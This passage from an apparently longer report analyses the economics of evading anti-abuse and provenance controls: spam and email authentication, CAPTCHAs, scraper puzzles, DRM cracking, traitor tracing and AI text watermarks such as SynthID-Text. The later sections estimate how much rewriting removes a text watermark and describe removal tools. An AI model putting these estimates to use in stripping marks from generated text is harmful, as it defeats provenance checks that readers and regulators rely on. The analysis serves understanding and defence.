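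Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347,590,389 of these messages advertising an online pharmacy. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly 83 million. The messages brought 10,522 visits to the shop and 28 sales, one for every 12.4 million messages, and the sales would have been worth $2,731.88. Revenue per message was therefore

$2,731.88 ÷ 347,590,389 ≈ $0.0000079,

or $7.86 per million messages. A charge of one cent per message would have cost the sender about $3.5 million. Even a thousandth of a cent would have exceeded the revenue, and the sender probably kept only about half of that, because shops of this kind typically paid commissions of 40–50%.

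The margin was already so thin that paying someone else to send the messages would have lost money. Spam delivery sold for just under $80 per million messages, ten times what those messages brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves rather than for clients, and suggest that such spammers may be vulnerable to new defences.

With only 28 sales, chance alone could have changed the result by a third or more, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. These limits matter little here, because even if the true revenue were ten times higher, a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would still wipe it out.

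A puzzle would have to take minutes because spammers can use hijacked computers, which cost them far less than honest senders pay for their own. On a computer that costs $1 a day, 0.7 seconds of work costs as much as one Storm message earned. But Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) report in *Click Trajectories* that hijacked computers in Asia sold for $5–10 per thousand. A spammer who pays one cent for such a machine and keeps it for ten days pays a tenth of a cent per day, a thousandth of the $1 rate. The puzzle would then have to take a thousand times longer, more than 11 minutes, to cost the spammer the same amount.

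### Banks as a choke point

On Storm's figures, blocking one message costs the spammer less than a thousandth of a cent, and the spammer can send another. Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. Over three months in 2010, they gathered nearly a billion links from spam, followed them to the shops being advertised and made more than 100 purchases. Most spammers worked on commission for larger businesses, known as affiliate programs, which ran the shops and took the payments. Only three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the drugs, replica goods and pirated software advertised in the spam.

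A program that lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar. Replacing a bank took days or weeks of checks, and Levchenko and colleagues found no payment company that would open an account in less than five days. Banks also hold back part of a risky merchant's income, commonly 10% for three to six months, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. A merchant who loses the account is likely to lose that money too.

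Levchenko and colleagues compared banks only with web hosts and sellers of web addresses, but banks can be roughly compared with filters too. McCoy and colleagues say that the lost reserve can exceed $1 million. At Storm's revenue per message, a filter would have to stop about 127 billion more messages to cost a spammer $1 million. That is about as much spam as the whole world sent in a day, by one estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite.

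The 2011 findings suggested that pressure on banks would work, and McCoy and colleagues tested this. Visa tightened its rules that year, and brand owners began complaining to the card networks about particular merchant accounts. The researchers followed 40 affiliate programs for two years by placing orders, 429 of which went through. All but a handful of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days.

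After losing an account to a complaint, a program took its next payment through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 46% when an account closed without a complaint. The share of programs from which the researchers could buy nothing more rose only slightly, from 18% to 21%. So complaints usually forced programs to make an expensive switch to another bank rather than shut down. The exception was pirated software, where one large manufacturer went after every program and every new account, and many of the sellers shut down. Card networks and brand owners did not choose their targets at random, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of a complaint, but the sellers also blamed payment problems in messages to their spammers.

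The surviving drug sellers found ways round the pressure, but these had drawbacks. Some asked new customers for photo identification to screen out test purchases, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were still going through. Others dropped brand names that customers recognised, or risked heavy fines by disguising drug sales as groceries or cosmetics. Buyers also may not follow a seller to a new form of payment. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When it lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

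This kind of pressure could affect a content farm, which depends on an advertising company for income, but it would do little to a propaganda office funded by a government.

### Signed e-mail

E-mail also has its own provenance controls. The basic protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a swindler can pose as a bank. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which receivers check against a key the owner publishes. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. The owner can also use it to ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, or to take no action.

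The last option makes a missing signature evidence of forgery, which it isn't for photographs. A bank that authenticates all its mail and asks for rejection has told every receiver to distrust any message in its name that fails the checks.

These standards also distribute the burden very differently from Hashcash. An honest bulk sender does most of the work once, when setting them up, and almost none per message. A swindler can't obtain the bank's signature by doing more computing, and has to break into the bank's systems or register a similar-looking domain. Such a domain is cheap, and the swindler can validly sign mail from it, because authentication shows which domain a message came from but not whether the domain's owner is honest. The main penalty is that some readers will notice the wrong name, which counts as a quality loss in the evader's decision.

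Many domain owners didn't adopt the standards until they were required to. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to use all three standards and to ask receiving servers to reject mail that failed the checks. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agencies with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

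Large mail providers can apply similar pressure by refusing to deliver mail. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023), unauthenticated mail reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Google and Yahoo then set stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Google applies these rules to anyone sending roughly 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google first returned temporary errors for mail that broke the rules, then began gradually rejecting it in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. It tightened enforcement again in November 2025, according to Palisade's *Google's stricter email sender rules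 (Nov 2025)*.

Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. That implies about 143 billion still arrived. Google also counted 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, but the bigger problem is that the unauthenticated total also falls when spammers start signing their messages, so we can't use the drop to work out how much fraud the rules prevented.

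### The price of passing as a person

Websites that offer free accounts have often required people to solve a CAPTCHA to sign up. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a row of distorted letters, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues showed that for spammers it amounted to a small fee. Services paid workers in low-wage countries to solve the puzzles and sold the answers for as little as $1 per thousand, or a tenth of a cent each.

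That is still 127 times what a Storm message earned. A site that required a CAPTCHA for every message would have made a campaign like Storm's unprofitable. But sites usually require one only when someone opens an account, and at Storm's rate the spammer recovers the fee after 127 messages.

Software has since taken over much of the work. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes an image-recognition program that solved all the picture puzzles it was given in Google's widely used system. An attacker with such a program pays for computing instead of human labor.

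Many platforms also require a phone number, and resellers rent numbers to people who need a confirmation code for a fake account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge launched an index of these prices in December 2025. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

Even the Japanese price may not deter anyone if the account lasts. If each post is worth a dollar to a propaganda office and one account publishes 100 posts, the account adds about five cents to the cost of each post at the Japanese price and about a quarter of a cent at the American one. If the platform closes the account after two posts, the office loses money at the Japanese price, which comes to almost $2.50 per post, but can still afford the American price, which comes to 13 cents.

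### Puzzles against AI scrapers

Proof of work has returned on websites that struggle with traffic from scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The best-known example is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after a scraper overwhelmed Iaso's server. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle much like Hashcash's before the page appears.

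The free-software project GNOME reported early success, with only about 3% of some 81,000 requests getting past the puzzle in two and a half hours. That figure doesn't show how many scrapers the amount of computation stopped, because many simple scrapers can't run the code that contains the puzzle and would have failed at any level of difficulty.

The puzzles took very little computation. At the default setting of the time, each one took about 65,000 hashes and earned a pass that lasted a week. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated in August 2025 that one small cloud server could earn passes to all of the roughly 11,500 sites then known to use Anubis in about six minutes. The same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. A site can raise the difficulty, but then somebody with a slow phone waits much longer than a scraper in a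 data centre, which is the problem Laurie and Clayton had identified earlier.

### When a charge per item is enough

Nobody has ever imposed a universal charge on e-mail, so the case that one would stop spam rests on calculation rather than experience. That calculation needs more than the advertised price. Let *p* be the price of one pass, *m* the number of items it covers and *r* the share of the price that the evader really pays. The evader then pays *rp*/*m* per item, and the charge deters an evader who has no cheaper route if this is more than the item would otherwise earn.

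Hashcash keeps *m* low because each solution covers one message to one person, but a spammer with stolen machines can bring *r* down to a thousandth. With a CAPTCHA at sign-up, the spammer pays the full market price but spreads it over every message the account sends. With Anubis, one small puzzle covers a week of page views. A defender can lower *m* by closing bad accounts sooner or by letting passes expire, and this may be easier than raising *p*, which also burdens honest users.

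Proof of work failed for e-mail because of the harm to honest users. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between how much mail honest senders send and how much spammers can send, but found a factor of only four or eight. A watermark doesn't need that gap, because people who don't want to hide where a picture came from have no reason to remove the mark. The provider can make removal as difficult as possible, provided the mark doesn't spoil the picture and the detector doesn't flag unmarked pictures.

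However, most evaders earn more per item than spammers do. A one-cent charge per message would have been more than a thousand times what Storm's operators earned from each message, but the same charge is only a fifth of what the content farm's article is worth.

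## What copy protection shows about a single break that serves everyone

A charge on each e-mail would cost a spammer money for as long as the spam continued. Most of the effort of evading copy protection comes only once, because after one person has unlocked a film or game, everyone else can use the copy. Publishers have had this problem for decades, and many still pay for protection that they expect to fail.

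Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets customers use a file only in the ways its publisher allows, for example on three devices or for one rental. The publisher encrypts the file, as a bank encrypts a message to a customer. The bank trusts its customer and only needs to keep outsiders from reading the message, but a film publisher has to give both the encrypted film and the key to a customer who may try to copy it. The key therefore has to be hidden from the customer in the player's chips or program code, where a skilled customer can look for it. Even a customer who never finds the key can record the film as it plays, since it has to reach the screen unencrypted.

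### One copy for everyone

In 2002, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, argued that no DRM system could keep popular content from leaking. The paper used "darknet" for any means of sharing copies, from floppy disks passed between friends to file-sharing networks. It assumed that some buyers of any mass-market film, song or program will be able to copy it, that people will copy whatever interests them, and that fast connections link these people. Even if making the first copy takes an expert, other people can then share it without any skill.

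The value of copy protection therefore depends on how widely copies spread. Suppose it takes $50,000 of expert work to open a game that a million people want for free. If everyone can get the same copy, the work costs five cents per person. If people share only within isolated groups of 50, each group needs its own expert and the cost is $1,000 per person. Biddle and colleagues thought that even weak DRM would be highly effective among isolated groups, but that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone at once. They expected lawsuits to keep closing central services, as they had closed the music-sharing service Napster, but they also expected groups of friends with overlapping membership to spread popular files almost as well as central services did.

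They also concluded that stronger protection can drive paying customers away, because a locked song is less useful to its buyer than a free copy without restrictions. Record companies had given up DRM on most downloads by 2009. Film studios and many game publishers kept it, which suggests that they saw some value in imperfect protection.

### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

The encryption on DVDs is the standard example of a system defeated by a single break. Every licensed player held a key that could open any disc. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs, and it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. The designers had planned to drop a leaked player key from later discs, but the encryption was so weak that programmers soon learned to open a disc without any player's key. The studios could not strengthen the encryption without making millions of existing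 players useless. Biddle and colleagues call such a system weak against "break once, break everywhere". In a strong system, what someone learned from breaking one player would not help them break another.

Blu-ray's designers planned for its copy protection to be broken. Under its main encryption system, AACS, players hold different sets of keys, and each disc carries data that only approved players can use to decrypt it. If somebody publishes a player's keys, the licensing body can leave that player out of the data on future discs, and honest owners of that player have to install an update. Some discs also carry BD+, a small program that runs in the player and checks for tampering. A studio can put a new version on its next release.

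Hackers began extracting AACS keys from software players within a year of the first discs. The licensing body revoked the keys in 2007, but new ones were circulating by about the time the next discs went on sale. BD+ was broken in early 2008, and its later versions delayed copying by weeks or months. So renewal let the studios protect new discs again for a while, which was impossible with DVDs. It didn't protect discs already sold or films already copied, since those copies were no longer encrypted.

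### Marking each customer's copy

A publisher can also give every customer a slightly different copy and use the differences to find out who leaked one. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing, a term that Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced in 1994 for pay-television keys. For a film, the publisher might prepare two nearly identical versions of each of 20 scenes. Choosing one version of each scene gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different copies, so the publisher can trace a leaked copy to its buyer.

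Two buyers can defeat this scheme by comparing their copies and mixing scenes from both. If the publisher assigned versions at random, the two copies will agree on about half the scenes. A film that takes the remaining scenes equally from each will match either buyer's copy in about 15 of the 20. But about 21,700 of the million possible copies match it at least that well by chance, so the publisher needs a longer code. With 400 short segments, each guilty buyer would match in about 300 and an innocent one in about 200. If the publisher accuses only buyers who match in at least 260, it will almost certainly catch both and very rarely accuse anyone else among a million customers. Larger conspiracies require even longer codes, and Gábor Tardos showed in 2003 that a length proportional to the square of the number of conspirators is enough.

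Tracing doesn't make copying harder, but it raises the expected penalty. Biddle and colleagues point out that people with a watermark detector at home can check whether they have removed a mark, while a buyer who doesn't know how a publisher marks its copies can't be sure. They doubted that such marks would easily stand up as evidence in court, since detection is statistical and sometimes wrong, and they expected individually marked copies to be expensive to distribute.

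The threat is most credible when few people have copies and each has something to lose. In 2004 the academy that awards the Oscars expelled a member after marks in leaked films led back to the copies he had received. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo* includes the 2024 announcement of TraceMark, which hides marks in games to trace and deter pre-release leaks.

An AI provider could use its watermark in the same way, by hiding a code in each picture for the account that made it. Distributing individually marked pictures would add almost no cost, since the provider already makes each picture separately. The mark would need at least 27 bits to distinguish 100 million accounts, and more to withstand several accounts working together. The extra information would make the mark less robust or easier to see, and honest users might object to having their account identified in everything they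 make.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, builds checks into the game's own program. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated how much revenue it saves. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, an online game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Sales figures for most games are secret, so Volckmann inferred the relative decline in sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players.

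A crack cut a game's revenue by about 19% in each week that followed, so earlier cracks caused larger total losses. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less overall than it would have with its protection intact. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing.

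A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose half of a game's remaining revenue arrives every four weeks. After *t* weeks the publisher has then earned a share 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/4</sup> of the total. Protection that lasts four weeks covers 50% of the revenue, and protection that lasts twelve weeks covers 87.5%. If a crack takes away 19% of whatever is still to come, the model gives these losses:

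| Crack appears | Revenue already earned | Loss in the model | Volckmann's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0% | 19% | about 20% (first week) |
| After 4 weeks | 50% | 9.5% | – |
| After 6 weeks | 65% | 6.7% | about 5% |
| After 12 weeks | 87.5% | 2.4% | close to zero |

Copy protection saves only part of the revenue earned while it holds, because most buyers would have paid even with a crack available. For a game that would earn $10 million if it were never cracked, the first four weeks of protection save $950,000, the next four save $475,000, and the four after that save about $240,000. A publisher that pays for Denuvo by the month, or loses customers who dislike it, will eventually do better to remove it. Volckmann puts that point at about three months, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

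The estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which may not follow sales closely, particularly if news of a crack changes who writes reviews. If crackers first attack games whose sales are about to fall anyway, the estimated loss from a crack will include part of that fall. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted an early crack, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The sample contains only games whose publishers thought Denuvo worth buying, so the 20% estimate may not apply to a small game that few people would pirate. The method also compares protected games before and after a crack, so it provides little information about buyers who stayed away because of Denuvo itself.

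### How fast Denuvo games fell in 2026

In 2017, crackers broke Denuvo's copy protection in one game within a day of the game's release (Schneier, 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*). Later versions were much harder to break. TechSpot reports that Maurice Heumann, a reverse-engineering expert, spent five months studying the protection in a single game.

At the end of 2025, the piracy community found a bypass that leaves Denuvo's checks in place and supplies the responses needed to pass them. TechSpot reported that in 2026 the bypass was used to crack major games such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release. According to tbreak, cracking had previously taken months of work on each game, but now one technique works on many. By late April, *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) was reporting that practically all single-player Denuvo games had been cracked.

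To use the bypass, players have to switch off important Windows security features and trust strangers' software with full control of the computer. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* calls this an exceedingly poor idea. Some players refuse and wait for a proper crack, which removes the checks from the game and requires neither.

Proper cracks have become faster too. An anonymous cracker called voices38 took about a month to crack the 2026 game *Pragmata*, while the protection on a new *LEGO Batman* game was broken almost as soon as the game went on sale, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). In early September, voices38 and a second cracker cracked six games in about 24 hours. Most had been on sale for years, so by Volckmann's figures these cracks cost their publishers very little.

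Volckmann's data end before the bypass appeared, and nobody has measured how many players accept its risks. If all pirates accepted them, a game bypassed on its first day would lose the whole benefit of protection. If they all waited a month for a proper crack, the publisher would keep about half. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, has promised updated versions, and TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* says the goal is probably to return to weeks or months without a crack.

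### The ban on circumvention tools

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 adds a legal risk to the technical difficulty of breaking copy protection. It forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids making, selling or giving away tools designed mainly for that purpose. Victims can claim up to $2,500 for each act or tool without proving what they lost, and anyone who breaks the law wilfully for profit can go to prison.

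The ban didn't stop DeCSS, because the program needed no further work from its authors once people had copied it. The ban has worked better against developers who can be identified and located. In 2024 Nintendo relied on section 1201 when it sued the makers of Yuzu, a program that ran Nintendo console games on other machines. The makers agreed to pay $2.4 million and withdrew Yuzu, but other people continued to develop copies of its code.

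Companies that use cracked software also face legal risk. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes a March 2026 ruling in which a California judge held that the DMCA applied to Chinese firms accused of using cracked design software, because a licence file that protected the software was in California. A firm with customers and assets to protect may well find a licence cheaper than this risk.

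Anonymous crackers are much harder to reach. Denuvo sued voices38 under the DMCA in September 2026 over 26 games. The cracker replied that everything would "continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). A court then let Denuvo demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Steam's owner, Valve. Reddit refused, and the others had nothing that identified voices38. The cracker had deleted one Steam account on the day the court approved the demands. In late November Denuvo asked for more time, until March 15, to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange (Sobiraj, *Denuvo versus voices38*, 2026), while the cracks continued.

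The lawsuit may still have frightened others. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO, a group that had been releasing bypasses for dozens of games, announced its end soon after the court's order. The timing suggests a connection, but the group may have had other reasons.

Losing even one cracker can matter, because very few people have the skill. In 2018 a single person, known as Voksi, was doing much if not most of the work of cracking Denuvo, according to Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018). Voksi stopped that summer after Denuvo took legal action, and PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi* predicted that cracks would slow down. The case was in Bulgaria, so section 1201 was not responsible, but the case suggests that prosecution can make a system harder to break when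 the authorities can find the people who break it. How much section 1201 itself has done this is unknown, since nobody can count the people it deterred from starting.

An AI watermark doesn't lock anything, so section 1201 probably doesn't cover tools that remove one. Lawmakers have begun to write separate rules for AI marking.

### How far the comparison holds for watermarks

A game publisher can buy a new version of Denuvo for each release, so a crack for one game may not work on the next. An AI provider usually marks all of a model's outputs with the same scheme, so a tool that removes the mark from one picture may work on all of them. If a removal tool took five months to develop, as long as Heumann's study of Denuvo, it would cost $50,000 at an assumed $10,000 a month. If evaders used it on one in 10,000 of Google's ten billion marked items, or one million items, development would cost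 five cents per item.

Biddle and colleagues similarly note that a pay television operator's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key. Satellite companies, which send one signal to millions of homes, were already changing their keys every few seconds.

But a picture with its watermark removed is less useful to other people than a cracked game. Everyone who wants to play a game can use the same cracked copy, whereas someone who needs a fake photograph of a fire can't use one of a flooded high street. Evaders can share the removal tool, but each of them still has to run it on every picture, accept the damage it does and risk detection. In this respect, watermark removal is more like the Denuvo bypass, which also places some burden on each player, than a proper crack.

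Renewing the watermark could restore part of the fixed cost of evasion. Suppose the provider uses ten successive versions of its watermark while marking those ten billion items, and evaders need a new tool for each version. If every tool takes as much work as the first, they spend $500,000, or 50 cents for each picture they clean. If each later tool takes only a tenth of the work, they spend $95,000, or 9.5 cents per picture. The Denuvo bypass suggests that the cost of the next break can fall sharply once somebody finds a method that works across versions.

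Changing only the secret key helps against an evader who has stolen or worked out the old key, and should also stop that evader from forging marks under the new one. It does not help against Zhang and colleagues' random-walk attack, which never uses the key. A new scheme that hides the mark differently could defeat tools built for the old scheme, but an attack that replaces most of the picture's fine detail may remove marks from both schemes.

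Providers can renew a watermark more easily than film studios could renew Blu-ray's protection, because they can update a detector on their own server without changing devices in people's homes. Biddle and colleagues dismissed watermarks largely because, in the plans of the time, millions of consumer devices would contain detectors that shared one secret key. A server avoids that weakness, but it has to keep testing for old keys to identify old pictures. If one key wrongly matches one unmarked picture in a million, 100 keys will match about one in 10,000. At a million checks of unmarked pictures a day, false matches would rise from one to about 100. The provider could make each test stricter, but would miss more marks that editing had weakened.

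The benefit of renewal also depends on how quickly evaders catch up. If the provider changes its scheme every 24 weeks and a working tool takes 12 weeks to appear, evaders have no tool for half the time. If the tool takes one day, they are without one for less than 1% of the time. An evader who can wait may hold a picture back until the new tool is ready, but someone who wants to pass off a picture as today's flood can't, and may use an unmarked generator instead. The provider also has to switch its older models to the new scheme or withdraw them. Otherwise, evaders will keep using those models to make pictures with a mark they already know how to remove.

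## Text watermarks and the cost of rewriting

An image generator can hide a watermark in colour changes too small to notice, but a language model can't do the same with text because readers see every word. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, calls text a very compressed medium for this reason. A text watermark has to use the choices a model already makes between equally suitable words, and an evader can undo those choices by rewording the text. How much rewording that takes depends on how the watermark works.

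### How SynthID-Text chooses words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, after "The path was steep and", "narrow" might have a probability of 60% and "rocky" 40%.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google's method, SynthID-Text, which changes only the random pick. In its simplest form it works like this:

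1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding four tokens to produce a number, the seed.
2. The seed gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can recompute them.
3. The software draws two tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. It settles ties at random.
4. The winner becomes the next token, and the process starts again.

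The full version runs a knockout tournament among more candidates, with a new set of scores in each round. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence, but later rounds add less.

The method favours high scores without favouring particular words. The seed changes with the preceding words, so "narrow" may score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next. Averaged over seeds, each of the two draws is equally likely to win, so "narrow" still comes up 60% of the time.

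To test a text, the detector uses the key to recompute each token's score, then averages the scores. It doesn't need the language model, so a test takes little compute. Text by a writer who doesn't know the key will average about 0.50.

### How much evidence a passage holds

In the version with one round, the average score of marked text depends on how often the model has a real choice. If the two draws are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, so its chance of a 1 is three in four. If both draws are the same token, the chance is one in two. The average score is therefore

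0.5 + 0.25*D*,

where *D* is the probability that the two draws differ. If *D* is 0.6, marked text averages 0.65.

In 200 tokens, or about 150 words, ordinary text has 100 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.1. Marked text has 130, which is 30 ÷ 7.1 = 4.2 standard deviations above chance. About one in 90,000 ordinary texts would score that high.

If an evader rewrites the text and 30% of the signal survives, the average falls to 0.545 and the total to 109. That is only 1.3 standard deviations above chance, and about one in ten ordinary texts scores as high. The watermark can still be detected in a longer text, because the excess of ones grows in proportion to length while chance variation grows only with its square root. A text that keeps 30% of its signal needs 200 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 2,200 tokens to get back to 4.2 standard deviations.

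| Text | Average score | Standard deviations above chance at 200 tokens | Tokens needed for 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, unedited | 0.65 | 4.2 | 200 |
| Half the signal left | 0.575 | 2.1 | 800 |
| 30% of the signal left | 0.545 | 1.3 | about 2,200 |
| Marked, unedited, little choice of words (*D* = 0.15) | 0.5375 | 1.1 | 3,200 |

The last row explains why exact text is hard to mark. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the only right word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Much program code is equally fixed, although its comments are not. If a person asks the model only to correct the grammar of a draft, the mark can appear only in the corrections. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible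 next words, which leaves less room for a mark.

Editing weakens the signal out of proportion to the number of words changed. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so one changed token can spoil five scores. If someone changes 5% of the tokens at random, about 77% (0.95<sup>5</sup>) of the scores are unaffected. If someone changes 25%, only 24% are.

People who reword a text also tend to reuse some of its phrases. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* tested an earlier watermark and found that, after people heavily paraphrased the text, a detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. In the worked example, a text that kept half its signal would need to be about that long.

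### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including some released long before the law took effect. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user.

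Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. It adds that it is debatable whether the resulting text is still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, but not if another model does.

Few people can test a text for Claude's watermark. The detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own Claude output. In late November, Stellman (2026) was still explaining why the labs closely guard their detectors and keys, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

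OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, partly because it thought the mark was "trivial" to bypass (The Decoder, 2024). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, announced a new watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, and that software developers anywhere could opt in. Only approved researchers and expert organizations would get the detector.

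TextGrain limits how much of the randomness in each word choice the watermark may use. This preserves more of the model's natural variety but, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) points out, also makes the mark harder to find. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, which allowed one false alarm in a hundred, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. If all the passages had carried equally strong signals, doubling the length should have raised the rate to about 98%, so some passages probably gave the model much less choice than others. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

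That result fits the worked example fairly well. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector would catch about 98% of unedited 200-token texts and 14% of those that kept 30% of their watermark signal. The match is only rough because OpenAI's scheme is different, but it suggests that fairly modest editing defeats a text watermark in short passages.

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini chatbot since 2024 and now marks most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found that only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers could use the text detector. Google opened a detector to everyone in October 2026. If it works on text as well as images, people trying to remove Gemini's watermark can now use it to check whether they have succeeded.

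### The removal tools of August 2026

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were offering programs to remove the watermark. The most popular was Watermarks Remover, whose first version took the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer about five hours to build. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the program had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub by August 19. If the tool works, the one-time effort of building one is clearly small.

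Most of the tools strip metadata and hidden characters, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Stripping metadata removes the signed record that Claude attaches to some files. But Anthropic says its text watermark contains no hidden characters, so deleting them does not affect it. The watermark is a pattern in the word choices, and removing it requires substantial rewriting. On August 13, SC Media reported that Meyer and some other developers admitted their tools could not yet do this. Six days later, Stanciuc said Meyer's program also rewrites text, but with no guarantee that this removes the watermark.

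Nobody outside Anthropic could test such claims at the time, because the company had not released a detector. The first tools may not have had marked text from Claude to work on, since Anthropic was still describing the watermark as a feature of future models on August 14. 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, says Business Insider could not assess how well any of the tools worked. PyPI's *dewatermark*, the description of another removal program, is more candid than most, saying that its developers don't claim to remove a company's watermark unless they have a compatible detector to check the result.

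The methods behind the better tools probably work to some extent, because researchers have repeatedly weakened similar watermarks by rewriting the text. How often a particular program removes Claude's mark remains unproven, and a customer who buys the program can't find out.

### The price of rewriting 1,000 words

A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, so a model that rewrites it reads about 1,300 tokens and writes about as many. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the rewrite costs 1.3 cents. A small model at 50 cents per million would do it for 0.13 cents.

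Checking the result costs far more. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read the article, which comes to 36 cents at the earlier wage of $5.47 an hour. That is 27 times the price of the more expensive rewrite, and it covers only one reading and no corrections.

The content farm can't afford this check on its five-cent articles. With the same quality loss and detection rate as before, the farm profits from evasion only if a rewrite costs less than 0.6 cents. For a 1,000-word article, that requires a model priced below about $2.25 per million tokens. The farm would therefore use a cheap model and publish the results unread. The student with the $200 essay would hardly notice the cost of either the rewrite or the check.

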